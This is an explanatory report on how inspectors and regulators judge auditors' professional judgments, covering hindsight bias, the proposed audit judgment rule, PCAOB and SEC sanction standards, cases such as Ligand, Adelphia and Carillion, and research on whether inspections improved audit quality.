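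Peecher and Piercey found that people judged the auditor too harshly when the correct probability of negligence was fairly low, and not harshly enough when it was fairly high. The pattern held in both detailed and abstract cases, whether people looked back on an outcome or considered it in advance.

In the goodwill example, Adams would be more likely than Chen to be blamed unfairly. Adams was probably careful, so the collapse should make an observer only slightly more suspicious, but people tend to become too suspicious. Chen was probably careless, and people may blame Chen too little. If the bias favors the auditor half the time, a rule that simply told evaluators to be more lenient would make some judgments worse.

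Experimenters have also tried to reduce the effect of outcomes by instructing evaluators. Warning them about the effect did little, but telling them that using the outcome was irrational, or stressing how serious the evaluation was, worked much better. However, evaluators who ignored the outcome completely would lose real evidence, as the 21% shows.

These biases probably matter less in inspections than in court. A lawsuit usually begins after a company has collapsed or corrected its accounts, whereas inspectors mostly review audits in which nothing has visibly gone wrong. But inspectors follow news about the companies, and a profit warning issued since the audit could easily influence their view of a growth forecast.

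### Would an audit judgment rule help?

In the United States, the business judgment rule gives company directors some protection from hindsight. Courts generally do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with proper information, even if it lost a great deal of money. Some accounting scholars, including Peecher, Solomon and Trotman in 2013, have suggested an equivalent for auditors. Under an audit judgment rule, courts and inspectors would have to accept a judgment that an auditor made rigorously and in good faith, even if they thought most auditors would have decided otherwise.

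The SEC Advisory Committee on Improvements to Financial Reporting (2008) proposed a milder version while looking for ways to make accounts simpler and more useful to investors. *Panel Discussion* (2008), a briefing paper for a PCAOB meeting that February, describes the proposal. The committee wanted the SEC to adopt a "judgment framework" for accounting decisions and the PCAOB to adopt a similar one for auditing decisions. Such a framework describes how to make a sound judgment, so that auditors know in advance what a reviewer will look for, but it need not stop the reviewer from disagreeing. The committee delivered its final report, with 25 recommendations, that August (SEC, 2008).

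Sixteen years later, two commenters on AS 1000 still wanted the PCAOB to write a framework. It declined, saying that the task was outside the scope of the project and that broad principles leave auditors room to respond to the circumstances of each audit. The profession has produced guidance, such as the Center for Audit Quality's *Professional Judgment Resource* (2019), but neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has endorsed it, so an auditor who follows every step has no assurance that an inspector will be satisfied.

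A full audit judgment rule would make the most difference to the dispute between Adams and Diaz. An inspector who agreed with Diaz would have to accept Adams's conclusion and could no longer report the disagreement as a finding of insufficient evidence. The rule would not protect Baker, who cannot show any rigor. Whether it protected Chen would depend on what "rigorous" meant. If inspectors took a long memo as proof of rigor, the rule would protect Chen and reward paperwork. If rigor included dealing with the evidence against a conclusion, inspectors would still have to judge the memo's reasoning, and auditors could still complain that the inspectors had judged it wrongly.

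The comparison with directors is also weaker than it looks. Shareholders want directors to take some risks, because a company that never takes any will earn little, but they gain nothing when an auditor takes a risk on a doubtful number. Supporters of the rule want auditors to be free to take a different kind of risk, by trying new ways of auditing. They say auditors stick to traditional procedures, even when they think these are less effective, because they fear that inspectors or lawyers will attack unfamiliar ones. Protecting honest judgments should then encourage auditors to experiment.

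Kang, Piercey and Trotman (2019), in *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, tested this with audit managers and seniors, who plan and run much of the work on an audit. The rule had the opposite effect. Auditors working under it were less likely to choose an innovative procedure, particularly when the audit was risky, even though they believed it would work better. The researchers had suspected this might happen, because the rule protects only auditors who can defend the rigor of their decisions, and having to prepare that defense may make a familiar method more attractive.

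In a further experiment, experienced auditors did not become more willing to innovate even when their firm's national office, the central team that advises on difficult questions, affirmed that the procedures were reasonable.

The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that an audit judgment rule would quickly make auditors more inventive. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a rule that had been in force for years. Directors have seen courts leave their decisions alone in many cases, and auditors might relax once they had seen inspectors do the same. The experiments also did not test whether the rule would make findings fairer, which is a separate argument for it.

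Some also worry that a company's audit committee would relax if nobody could second-guess the auditor. Kang, Trotman and Trotman (2015), in *The effect of an Audit Judgment Rule on audit committee members' professional skepticism*, asked committee members what questions they would put to the auditor, the finance chief and the head of internal audit about an accounting estimate. Under the rule, the members felt more accountable for the accounts themselves. When the auditor also used innovative procedures, they felt more comfortable with the estimate. On average, neither change affected how many questions they asked or how probing those were, although the results varied with the members' backgrounds. The study gives little support to the fear that committees would stop checking, but it may not be good for members to feel more comfortable with a doubtful estimate.

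### When a finding works like a new rule

Auditors also complain, more practically, that they sometimes learn what a standard requires only when an inspector says they have broken it. To change a standard, the PCAOB has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and get the SEC's approval. An inspection finding goes through none of this. If inspectors decided that Adams needed evidence for all ten years of growth, other firms would soon start collecting ten years of evidence, and the requirement would have spread without anyone having had a chance to object.

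In 2026 a group of audit committee members who advise the Center for Audit Quality took up this complaint in a letter to the PCAOB. *Audit Committee Members Weigh In On PCAOB Strategic Priorities*, in Corporate Board Member, reports that they wanted the board's interpretations to be developed openly, through the people who write the standards, "rather than being shaped through inspections or enforcement". They also wanted inspection reports to separate severe findings from minor ones. The complaint therefore comes from directors who rely on auditors as well as from the firms under inspection, although the Center represents the audit profession.

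Some uncertainty about what a standard requires is unavoidable. A requirement for "sufficient" evidence has to apply to goodwill, lawsuits and doubtful loans, and nobody can write down in advance what is sufficient in every case. Someone has to decide the first hard case, and the firm involved will feel that it had no warning. Firms have a stronger complaint when inspectors apply a new reading of a standard to many of them at once, or when one inspection team accepts a method that another rejects.

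More written guidance also solves only part of the problem. The PCAOB's draft of AS 1000 would have required auditors to take into account all "relevant guidance", including the long explanatory releases that accompany its standards. Many firms replied that they could not tell which documents counted or which would prevail if two conflicted. The PCAOB narrowed the requirement to its formal auditing interpretations.

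The audit committee members pointed to the SEC, which has long let companies ask its staff about difficult accounting questions in advance. On June 25, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) introduced a similar process for auditors. A registered firm can now ask the Office of the Chief Auditor, which writes the board's standards, for its staff's informal view on a new standard or on how to apply an existing one, including the rules on quality control, ethics and independence. The board's aims include more consistent interpretation and quicker answers (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Unveils Firm Consultation Process to Drive Audit Quality Improvement*).

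Adams's firm could use the process before signing to ask how the standard on estimates applies when management forecasts growth at twice the past rate and has contracts for only part of the period. The people who write the standards would answer, and the firm would still have time to gather more evidence.

However, the staff's view is informal, and the PCAOB did not say that inspectors would have to follow it. The partner in charge would also remain responsible for the judgment. The board already holds partners responsible for significant judgments even when their firm's national office helped make them, so advice from outside the firm would be unlikely to excuse them either.

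The office does not plan to publish firms' requests, though it may issue public guidance on questions that come up often or would help other firms. Confidentiality should make firms more willing to admit they are unsure. But if the staff tell one firm that three years of contracts are enough and never publish the answer, its competitors may keep collecting ten years of evidence, or may collect too little and learn the staff's view from an inspector.

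## When does a poor judgment lead to punishment?

Most poor judgments that inspectors find go unpunished. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed parts of more than 880 audits. It completed 37 disciplinary cases that year, 33 of them about the performance of an audit, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Cases can take years, so the two figures mostly cover different audits, but criticism is clearly far more common than punishment.

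Part of the reason is legal. An inspector only has to conclude that the auditor lacked enough evidence, but the board must bring specific charges and let the accused answer them before it can punish anyone. It must then set out what they did, which rule they broke and why the sanction is justified. These requirements are in section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under the same section, the board "may" investigate and "may" impose sanctions, so it can also take no further action once the firm has repaired the audit.

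### From an inspection to a hearing

The PCAOB can investigate a possible violation however it learns of it, including through an inspection. In 2008 its inspectors raised questions about Ernst & Young's audits of Medicis, a drug company that the firm had audited for more than 20 years. The PCAOB later announced a settled order against the firm and four of its partners. The order found that they had not properly evaluated Medicis's reserve for returned products in three years of audits.

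The board can demand testimony and documents from an audit firm, but it can only ask the audited company for them unless the SEC issues a subpoena. A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its registration for the refusal alone. The board must also tell the SEC about any investigation that may involve a breach of securities law, and it can hand the case over.

Nearly all cases settle, including 36 of the 37 in 2025. Firms often settle without admitting or denying the findings, so the published order gives the board's account of a judgment that nobody has defended at a hearing.

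An auditor who refuses to settle gets a hearing and can then ask the SEC to review any sanction. The request suspends the sanction unless the SEC decides otherwise. The auditor can then challenge the SEC's decision in a federal appeals court.

Mark Laccetti, an Ernst & Young partner, took his case to an appeals court. His filing with the SEC recounts that the board's investigators questioned him for four days in late 2007. They had refused to let a technical expert attend to help his lawyer, although a dispute over an accounting judgment is hard for a lawyer to follow without an accountant present. The board charged him in October 2009. In 2018, more than ten years after the testimony, the court threw out the sanctions because the investigators had excluded the expert.

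### How much fault each sanction requires

Section 105(c) divides the sanctions into two tiers. For any violation, including a single negligent one, the board can censure the auditor, order more training and impose a fine. The board must show that the auditor was repeatedly negligent, was reckless, or broke a standard knowingly or on purpose before it can suspend or bar a person, revoke a firm's registration, limit what either may do, or impose the larger fines.

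Chen, the auditor in the invented goodwill example, wrote a long memo that left out past sales growth of 3%. If Chen overlooked that figure, the omission is one negligent act, and the board could fine Chen but not impose a bar. If Chen was also careless about a second account, the board could impose a bar. It could also do so for the omitted growth rate alone if Chen had noticed the 3% and left it out to avoid a quarrel with management.

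The memo would look the same whether Chen forgot the figure or hid it. Inspectors can fault the work based on the file, but investigators usually need emails and testimony to prove recklessness or intent.

A barred person also cannot take an accounting or financial management job at a public company unless the board or the SEC consents. Supervisors can be punished too if they fail to oversee someone who breaks the rules. They have a defense if the firm had sound procedures, they carried out their own duties under them, and they had no reason to think others were ignoring the procedures.

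### The SEC's test for a single bad decision

Under Rule 102(e) of its rules of practice, the SEC can itself censure, suspend or bar accountants who appear before it, including those who audit public companies. In the 1990s a federal appeals court criticized the agency for never saying clearly when carelessness was enough to justify discipline, and the SEC responded with its *Amendment to Rule 102(e) of the Commission's Rules of Practice* (1998).

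The SEC first proposed to act on a single "unreasonable" error that risked making a company's filing misleading. Accountants objected that this would make them afraid to use their best judgment. The SEC partly agreed and raised the threshold to a single instance of "highly unreasonable" conduct when the auditor knew or should have known that the matter needed extra scrutiny. Such conduct is worse than ordinary negligence but falls short of recklessness, which the SEC defines as an "extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger the auditor knew of or must have seen. Ordinary negligence can still lead to punishment if it is repeated and shows a lack of competence. Two separate lapses in one audit may be enough. Congress later put the same test into the U.S. Code.

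| Level of fault | PCAOB, section 105(c) | SEC, Rule 102(e) |
|---|---|---|
| One negligent act | Censure, training, fine of up to $100,000 for a person or $2 million for a firm | No sanction under this rule |
| One highly unreasonable act where extra scrutiny was due | Same as for one negligent act, unless it was reckless | Censure, suspension or bar |
| Repeated negligence | Also bars, suspensions, revocation, limits on work, and fines of up to $750,000 for a person or $15 million for a firm | Censure, suspension or bar, if it shows a lack of competence |
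| Recklessness, knowledge or intent | Same as for repeated negligence | Censure, suspension or bar |

The fines are the amounts written in the Act, before adjustment for inflation, and they apply to each violation. One firm paid $25 million in 2024.

The PCAOB can therefore fine an auditor for one ordinary mistake that Rule 102(e) does not cover. But the SEC can bar an auditor for one very bad decision, while the PCAOB would have to prove recklessness or find a second failing to impose a bar.

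The SEC's test compares what the auditor did with what a reasonable auditor would have done at the time, without hindsight. For the same reason, an auditor whose work was highly unreasonable is not excused if the accounts turn out to be right. Good faith may reduce the sanction but is not a complete defense. The kind of audit judgment rule some scholars want would protect more auditors than the SEC's test does.

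Applying the levels of fault also takes judgment, and the people who apply them disagree. In a case decided by the D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, the SEC had accused two auditors of recklessly ignoring "unmistakable red flags" at a company called Cal Micro. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, dismissed the charges because recklessness had to come close to an actual intent to help the fraud. The SEC disagreed. The court ruled for the auditors on a different ground, that the SEC had applied its 1998 rule to a 1994 audit.

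### Deloitte and the returned drugs

In 2007 the PCAOB disciplined a Big Four firm for the first time, over Deloitte's audit of the drug company Ligand's 2003 accounts (Hamilton, 2007, *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time*). Ligand's customers could return unsold products, so it could book a sale at once only if it could reasonably estimate how much would be returned.

The judgment at issue was whether Ligand's estimates of product returns were reasonable. According to the PCAOB (2007), the company had "consistently and substantially underestimated its product returns", and the partner in charge, James Fazio, did not adequately consider that record. He also did too little about signs that Ligand might be unable to make a reasonable estimate. When his team later checked the 2003 estimate against actual returns, he put the shortfall at $520,190. The board thought a proper analysis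 would have shown a shortfall of $3.1 million.

The board faulted Deloitte for leaving Fazio in charge of the audit without taking meaningful steps to check the work. Before the firm signed the opinion, some of its managers had concluded that he should stop auditing public companies, and then that the firm should ask him to resign. The firm had also rated the audit as riskier than normal.

Deloitte accepted a censure and a $1 million fine, and agreed to document its new procedures for dealing with doubts about a partner. Fazio accepted a bar but could apply to return after two years. Neither admitted or denied the findings.

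Ligand later restated its accounts, cutting its 2003 product revenue by about $59 million, or 52%. The restatement made the harm easy to see, but the PCAOB faulted Fazio for what he did and failed to do in the audit. Most cases now go ahead without a restatement. Cornerstone Research found that only one of the 33 audit cases the PCAOB completed in 2025 referred to an announced restatement.

The case against the firm was also easier to judge than the case against the partner. Reasonable auditors can differ about how many drugs customers will return, but a firm would struggle to defend leaving a risky audit to someone its own managers wanted to remove.

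### Adelphia and the inherited judgment

Gregory Dearlove took over Deloitte's audit of the cable company Adelphia in 2000. The Rigas family, which founded and controlled Adelphia, also owned many businesses that traded with it. These businesses owed Adelphia more than $1 billion, and Adelphia owed them more than $1 billion. Its balance sheet showed only the difference, about $3 million.

FindLaw's *Gregory M. Dearlove v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, which reproduces the 2009 appeals court decision, explains why this was wrong. A company may subtract a debt from a claim only when both are with the same party. Otherwise, the company could hide a claim that is unlikely to be paid. For example, if a weak family business owed Adelphia $1 million and Adelphia owed a different family business $1.1 million, the accounts would show only a $0.1 million debt.

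Dearlove argued that his approval of the method was reasonable because earlier Deloitte partners had approved it too, and that the SEC needed an expert witness to say otherwise. Companies change audit partners partly so that the new partner will re-examine earlier judgments. The SEC found no sign in the working papers or anywhere else that Dearlove had considered whether the method was proper, even though he had rated the audit as much riskier than normal and the net amount had dropped sharply from earlier years.

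The rule about two parties was clear, so the accounting itself left little room for judgment. The SEC called it unreasonable for him to rely on his predecessors without checking, and found similar failings in how he handled other dealings with the family. The administrative law judge had found one highly unreasonable act as well as repeated unreasonable ones, and had barred him permanently. The SEC found only the repeated unreasonable acts and let him apply to return after four years. The court upheld the SEC's decision.

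The ruling gives the SEC a lot of power over auditors' judgments. Earlier audits count as evidence of what is reasonable, but the SEC may weigh them "in its own expert view", and it does not have to call an outside expert. An auditor who followed common practice after real thought would have a better case than Dearlove, but could still lose. But the court added that not every breach of the auditing standards amounts to improper conduct.

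### Marcum and the overloaded firm

According to regulators, Marcum, a mid-sized American firm, took on more audits of SPACs (shell companies) than it could handle. In June 2023 the SEC fined it $10 million and the PCAOB fined it $3 million, alleging failings in quality control across the firm. According to Logothetis, these showed up in individual audits as poor supervision and documentation, weak risk assessment, and weak review by a second partner.

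The only judgment that really mattered here was the decision to accept so many clients. The regulators did not need to prove that a particular estimate was unreasonable, because the same basic steps had gone wrong in one audit after another. A system case is therefore easier to bring than one like Chen's, where a lawyer can argue about growth rates for months.

Cases about a firm's quality control system also lead to larger fines. In 2025 the PCAOB's median fine for a firm was $500,000 when it alleged only quality control violations and $60,000 when it alleged only violations of auditing standards, according to Cornerstone Research. Some of this gap may reflect differences in the firms' size or other characteristics, since 10 of the 11 quality-control-only cases involved auditors outside the United States.

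### Carillion and the British procedure

Under the Audit Enforcement Procedure, which dates from 2016, Britain's FRC has to show that an auditor breached a "relevant requirement", such as an auditing standard. It does not have to prove a particular level of fault to use its heavier sanctions, but how careless or dishonest the auditor was affects how severe the sanction is.

The FRC fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its audits of Carillion, a construction and services company that collapsed in January 2018. The fine would have been £30 million without a discount for cooperation and admissions. Carillion's profits depended on estimates of how its long building contracts would turn out. The FRC faulted KPMG's judgment because the auditors accepted some of management's estimates even where they looked unreasonable. It also faulted their process because they had not gathered enough evidence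 to support their opinion.

The failings resemble those in the Ligand audit, where the auditor also gave too little weight to evidence against management. But the British public learned of the case much earlier, when the FRC announced its investigation within weeks of Carillion's collapse, more than five years before the fine.

### Why the PCAOB's cases stay secret

The PCAOB could not have made such an announcement. The Act keeps its investigations confidential and closes its hearings to the public unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties consent. If a sanction is put on hold during the SEC's review, the board publishes it only after the hold ends. Courts and private litigants cannot obtain the investigation documents in the meantime.

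Keeping charges secret protects auditors who have done nothing wrong, because a charge that the board later drops might still damage a firm's reputation and lead clients to leave. But an auditor who contests a charge can keep signing opinions for years without investors knowing about it. Secrecy also gives a guilty firm a reason to contest the charge, since delay postpones both the sanction and the publicity.

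Forman and Karageorge (2026) note in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* that the SEC can disclose its own cases when it files them. Investors may therefore hear of an accusation at the start or only after it has succeeded, depending on which regulator brings the case.

### Challenges to the board's powers

Auditors and their supporters have also questioned whether the board's powers are constitutional. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), an advocacy group and a small audit firm that inspectors had criticized asked the courts to shut the board down. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Supreme Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but left the board's powers intact.

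Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will. In July 2025 its new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person whom the SEC accuses of securities fraud has a right to a jury if the agency seeks a fine. The PCAOB also imposes fines without a jury, and an auditor could argue that a charge of careless auditing resembles a malpractice claim, which juries have long decided. The board could reply that the Court relied on the close resemblance between the SEC's charges and ordinary fraud, and that breaking a technical auditing standard is different. The auditor's argument is weaker against censures and bars because they are not payments of money.

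*Jarkesy* did not resolve how the rule applies to the PCAOB. The board kept fining auditors in 2025, and almost all of them settled. A firm that settles gives up its hearing, so courts get few chances to decide the question.

### Fewer cases since 2024

Enforcement grew quickly under Williams, who led the PCAOB from January 2022 to July 2025. According to Cornerstone Research, that period accounts for about three-quarters of all the fines in the board's history.

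| Year | PCAOB cases completed | Cases about audits | Fines in audit cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 42 | 29 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 46 | 37 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 51 | 40 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 37 | 33 | $17.6 million |

These totals overstate how often the board punished poor judgment. More than a third of its cases from 2022 to 2024 came from sweeps, in which it pursued many firms at once for the same violation, such as errors in a required form, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*. Four firms and individuals accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total value of fines in 2025, and the median fine was $175,000 for a firm and $29,000 for a person.

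Other penalties in an order are often more serious than the fine. The board censured every firm and person in its 2025 audit cases. About 82% of the firms had to make changes such as new procedures or training, and 7% also had to bring in an independent consultant. About one in five firms lost its registration, mostly for a limited time. A quarter of the cases against individuals ended in a permanent bar, while temporary bars averaged 2.8 years.

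Only five of the 33 audit cases in 2025 came after Williams left. The SEC's cases against auditors fell from seven in 2024 to two, and its fines fell from $16.5 million to $230,000. Forman and Karageorge link the decline to new leaders, a long government shutdown and a preference for traditional fraud cases. The PCAOB's 2026 budget cut enforcement funding by 15%, and Forman and Karageorge predict another large drop in its cases.

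Early evidence from 2026 supports them. King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* (2026) reports that the PCAOB had announced no enforcement cases since Logothetis became chairman in February, and that its enforcement staff had shrunk. The SEC has remained somewhat active. In March it settled with the audit firm EisnerAmper over alleged improper professional conduct (DLA Piper, 2026).

In November 2026 the PCAOB reorganized its enforcement division into five specialist units. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*, describes their work:

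- The strategic risk unit investigates audit failures linked to signs of fraud and major accounting problems.
- The superintelligence unit assesses risks from the use of superintelligence in public company audits and supports its appropriate use.
- The global network firm unit handles cases against the largest firms and other complex matters.
- The non-affiliated firm unit investigates smaller firms.
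- The international unit pursues firms outside the United States.

Logothetis said the change would help the board "hold bad actors accountable", and he wants enforcement to focus on conduct that puts investors at real risk. Whether a judgment like Chen's counts as such conduct could depend on how much money was at stake.

The board also plans to work closely with the SEC's accounting enforcement unit. King & Spalding expects the SEC to take over a substantial part of the PCAOB's caseload. If it does, the public will probably learn of more charges before the cases end. Auditors who make one ordinary mistake may have less to fear, because Rule 102(e) does not cover a single ordinary mistake and the SEC would have to rely on another law.

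## Did inspections and sanctions improve audits?

Most recent studies find that audits improved somewhat after public inspectors arrived, and that auditors did more work after inspectors criticized them. Some audits got worse after passing an inspection. There is less evidence that punishing one auditor makes others more careful.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The PCAOB began inspecting auditors in 2003, while several other changes were under way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made executives certify their companies' accounts and required auditors to give an opinion on larger companies' internal controls. Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, and its former clients had reason to reassure investors regardless of the law. Any improvement in audits after 2003 could therefore have come from these changes rather than from inspections.

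To measure the effect of inspections, researchers usually look for a comparison group. This is difficult in the United States because every firm that audits public companies is subject to inspection, so they have looked for auditors who were inspected later or not at all.

Suppose auditors in one country reported weak controls at 4% of companies before the inspectors came and at 7% afterwards. In a country that kept the inspectors out, the share rose from 4% to 6% over the same years. Something other than inspections probably caused two points of the first country's rise, which leaves one point to attribute to inspections. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without inspections.

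Researchers rarely see the audits themselves because the working papers are confidential. So most studies rely on proxies, measurable figures that should change when audit quality does.

| Proxy | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Errors that the auditor missed and someone later found | They are rare, and an error that nobody finds looks like a good audit |
| Adverse control opinions | How often auditors report a material weakness, a flaw in a company's controls that could let a serious error through | The number also rises if companies' controls get worse or auditors become overcautious |
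| Going-concern opinions | How often auditors warn that a company may not survive the next year | An auditor may add the warning for self-protection |
| Discretionary accruals | The part of the gap between profit and cash that a statistical model cannot explain | An unusual business can look like a dishonest one |
| Audit hours and fees | The effort that goes into an audit and its price | The extra hours may go into paperwork |
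| Earnings response coefficient | How far a share price moves for a given surprise in profit | It shows what investors believe about the accounts |

Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $6 million in cash, its accruals are $4 million, perhaps because customers have yet to pay. If a model based on similar companies predicts $3 million, the other $1 million is "discretionary" and may reflect managers' efforts to improve the figures. Many researchers ignore whether the discretionary amount is positive or negative, since managers can also hold profit back for a worse year.

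In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common proxies for audit quality with deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors found in particular audits. Several proxies predicted the deficiencies. But audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to have a deficiency, which Aobdia attributes to a "disclaimer effect". A rise in these opinions is therefore weak evidence of better auditing.

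### Where governments kept the inspectors out

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies registered with the SEC, but some governments refused to let it in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses. Their clients also showed less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better.

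Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspections caused the later gap. The gap appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that did not. But governments that keep foreign inspectors out may differ from others in ways that only began to matter later. The study measures the effect of the board's access, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors who expected an inspection but had not yet had one.

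### Audits of internal controls

Within the United States, researchers can compare firms that inspectors criticized heavily with firms they criticized lightly. DeFond and Lennox (2015) made this comparison for internal control audits in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*

Auditors had been reporting fewer weak controls. The share of Big Four clients given an adverse control opinion fell from 10.0% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010. Companies fixing their controls may not fully explain this decline, because the share also fell, from 19.9% to 3.8%, among clients whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at audits of controls, and the average share of inspected Big Four audits with a control-related deficiency rose from about 4% that year to 33% in 2013.

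DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 audit opinions on internal controls from 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. They tested whether an audit firm issued more adverse opinions after an inspection report found more deficiencies in its control audits. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms, yearly changes across the profession, and client features such as size and losses. When the share of a firm's inspected audits with control deficiencies rose from 2.7% to 38.5%, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%.

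The firms might only have become more cautious on paper. DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt it:

- Criticized firms issued more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were in fact wrong.
- Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it.
- Fees rose after heavy criticism, as they should if auditors did more work, although the rise was statistically significant only at the larger firms.
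- Criticism of other parts of the audit had no significant effect on control opinions.

The study is good evidence that auditors respond to specific criticism. It is weaker evidence that having inspections is better than having none, because every firm in the sample was subject to them. Eight firms issued 94% of the opinions, so the result depends heavily on changes at a few firms. In 2013, the Big Four still gave clean control opinions to 91% of the clients whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong.

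### What auditors did after an inspection

Aobdia could study individual inspected audits because he spent two years at the PCAOB with access to its confidential records. He used inspection data from 2003 to 2013, including company names, and data on the hours the eight largest firms spent on audits from 2008 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes the results. The PCAOB checked his work for confidential details but could not block his findings.

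After inspectors published a deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, compared with uninspected audits. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years later, those clients had fewer restatements. Aobdia argues that the findings must have concerned more than documentation, since fixing paperwork would not take so much more of partners' time. Auditors also spent more hours on uninspected audits if inspectors had found a deficiency in another audit by the same office or partner.

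By contrast, when an audit passed, its quality fell the next year and the hours spent on it fell the year after that. Audits that passed made up 72% of those inspected. Aobdia suggests that the teams relaxed because they were less likely to be inspected again soon, or that they decided they had been doing more than the standards required. Firms that specialized in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients were paying for better work. Aobdia still believes the overall effect of inspections was positive, and recommends more random inspections so that teams have less reason to relax after a pass.

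Chance may explain part of both results. An audit that fails in an unusually bad year will probably go better the next year even if no inspector comes, and an unusually good audit will probably be followed by a worse one. The rise in hours on audits that nobody had inspected is harder to explain by chance.

Audits improved most when inspectors also criticized the firm's quality control system, which supports the PCAOB's plan to examine these systems more closely. But criticism of one audit evidently also changed how auditors did others that weren't inspected, which is a good reason to keep reading audit files.

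Audit firms also inspect their own work, and these internal inspections are often predictable. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams concentrated their effort on the audits their firm later inspected, which made a good rating more likely. The accounts improved somewhat in those years, but the rating would overstate how carefully the teams usually worked.

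None of these studies shows how far ahead auditors look. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) proposes a model that separates fear of a finding this year from fear of closer inspection later. Suppose extra work costs a firm $105,000 and lowers its chance of a published finding from 20% to 10%, and a finding costs $1 million. The work saves $100,000 on average, so a firm that considered only this year would skip it. But if a finding also led to closer inspection that cost $80,000 the next year, the work would save another $8,000 on average and be worth doing.

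Liu and Matsuno assume in their model that firms with recent deficiencies face closer inspection. They plan to use the model to estimate what would happen if the PCAOB inspected every firm equally closely. They published the study's design in February 2026, before they had any results.

### What 170 inspectors saw

Inspectors can observe changes in audits that outsiders have to infer. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors from public audit regulators in 20 countries, or 27% of the inspection staff. In the survey, 78% said that auditors frequently or very frequently adjusted their audit procedures in response to inspections, and 69% said the same about firms' quality control systems. Only 46% saw frequent changes in firms' culture or in the example their leaders set.

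The inspectors also described how auditors responded to their feedback.

| Auditors' response | Inspectors who saw it frequently or very frequently |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Training across the firm | 83% |
| More audit effort or testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of management's estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's review of audit quality | 62% |
| Removing weaker partners from public-company audits | 39% |
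| Changes to controls over independence | 38% |
| Changes to partners' pay | 30% |

The inspectors most often saw increases in documentation, as critics of inspections would expect. But nearly two-thirds also saw frequent increases in testing and in scrutiny of estimates, where auditors exercise much of their judgment. And 39% often saw firms remove a partner, even though doing so is expensive.

When asked why auditors respond, 80% of the inspectors agreed that auditors want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that auditors want to reduce the risk of enforcement and fines. The figures were 90% and 81% in the Netherlands, Norway, the UK and the US, whose systems Hanlon and Shroff consider most like the PCAOB's. Yet in most countries the regulator is not allowed to publish its findings about a particular audit firm. If the inspectors are right, many regulators lack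 one of the most useful ways to influence auditors.

Auditors do not always respond to inspectors' feedback. Fifty-seven percent of inspectors agreed that auditors ignore feedback when they think the mistake was a one-off. Many inspectors also thought that auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about improving the audit, which probably reflects what their clients want.

Some inspectors suspected auditors of cheating. Only 8% said that auditors never "fix" closed audit files before an inspection, and 48% said it was rare, so up to 44% may have thought it happened more often. When asked whether auditors improperly obtained confidential information about coming inspections, 33% said never and 48% said rarely. Inspections had a weaker effect on discretionary accruals in places where inspectors suspected such leaks.

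The surveyed inspectors' pay and promotion depended only weakly on how well they inspected. Few said they had taken the job to get a better-paid one in the private sector later, and most cited an interest in auditing and a better work-life balance. Regulators with a formal program for evaluating their inspections were more likely to see audits improve. Most inspectors thought they had more authority than peer reviewers and worked in a culture better suited to finding deficiencies.

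The inspectors are hardly neutral, since people who choose to inspect audits probably believe that inspections work. Auditors in similar surveys are much more critical. Hanlon and Shroff therefore checked the inspectors' answers against company accounts. After inspections began, discretionary accruals fell more in countries where inspectors reported more testing, training, documentation and scrutiny of estimates, and more removals of weak partners. This makes it less likely that the inspectors were simply overrating their own work. But the answers were averages for about 20 regulators, and countries differ in many other ways that could affect company accounts.

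### Studies that found no improvement

DeFond and Lennox (2017) wrote that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved American audits. For example, Gramling and colleagues (2011) found that when inspectors criticized small firms' going-concern work, the firms did not issue significantly more or fewer going-concern opinions afterwards. Inspectors rarely make this kind of criticism, so the researchers had few cases to study. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that firms did not lose significant market share after a bad inspection report, which suggests that clients learned little from the reports or did not care. By contrast, Carcello and colleagues (2011) found that discretionary accruals fell after inspections of the Big Four.

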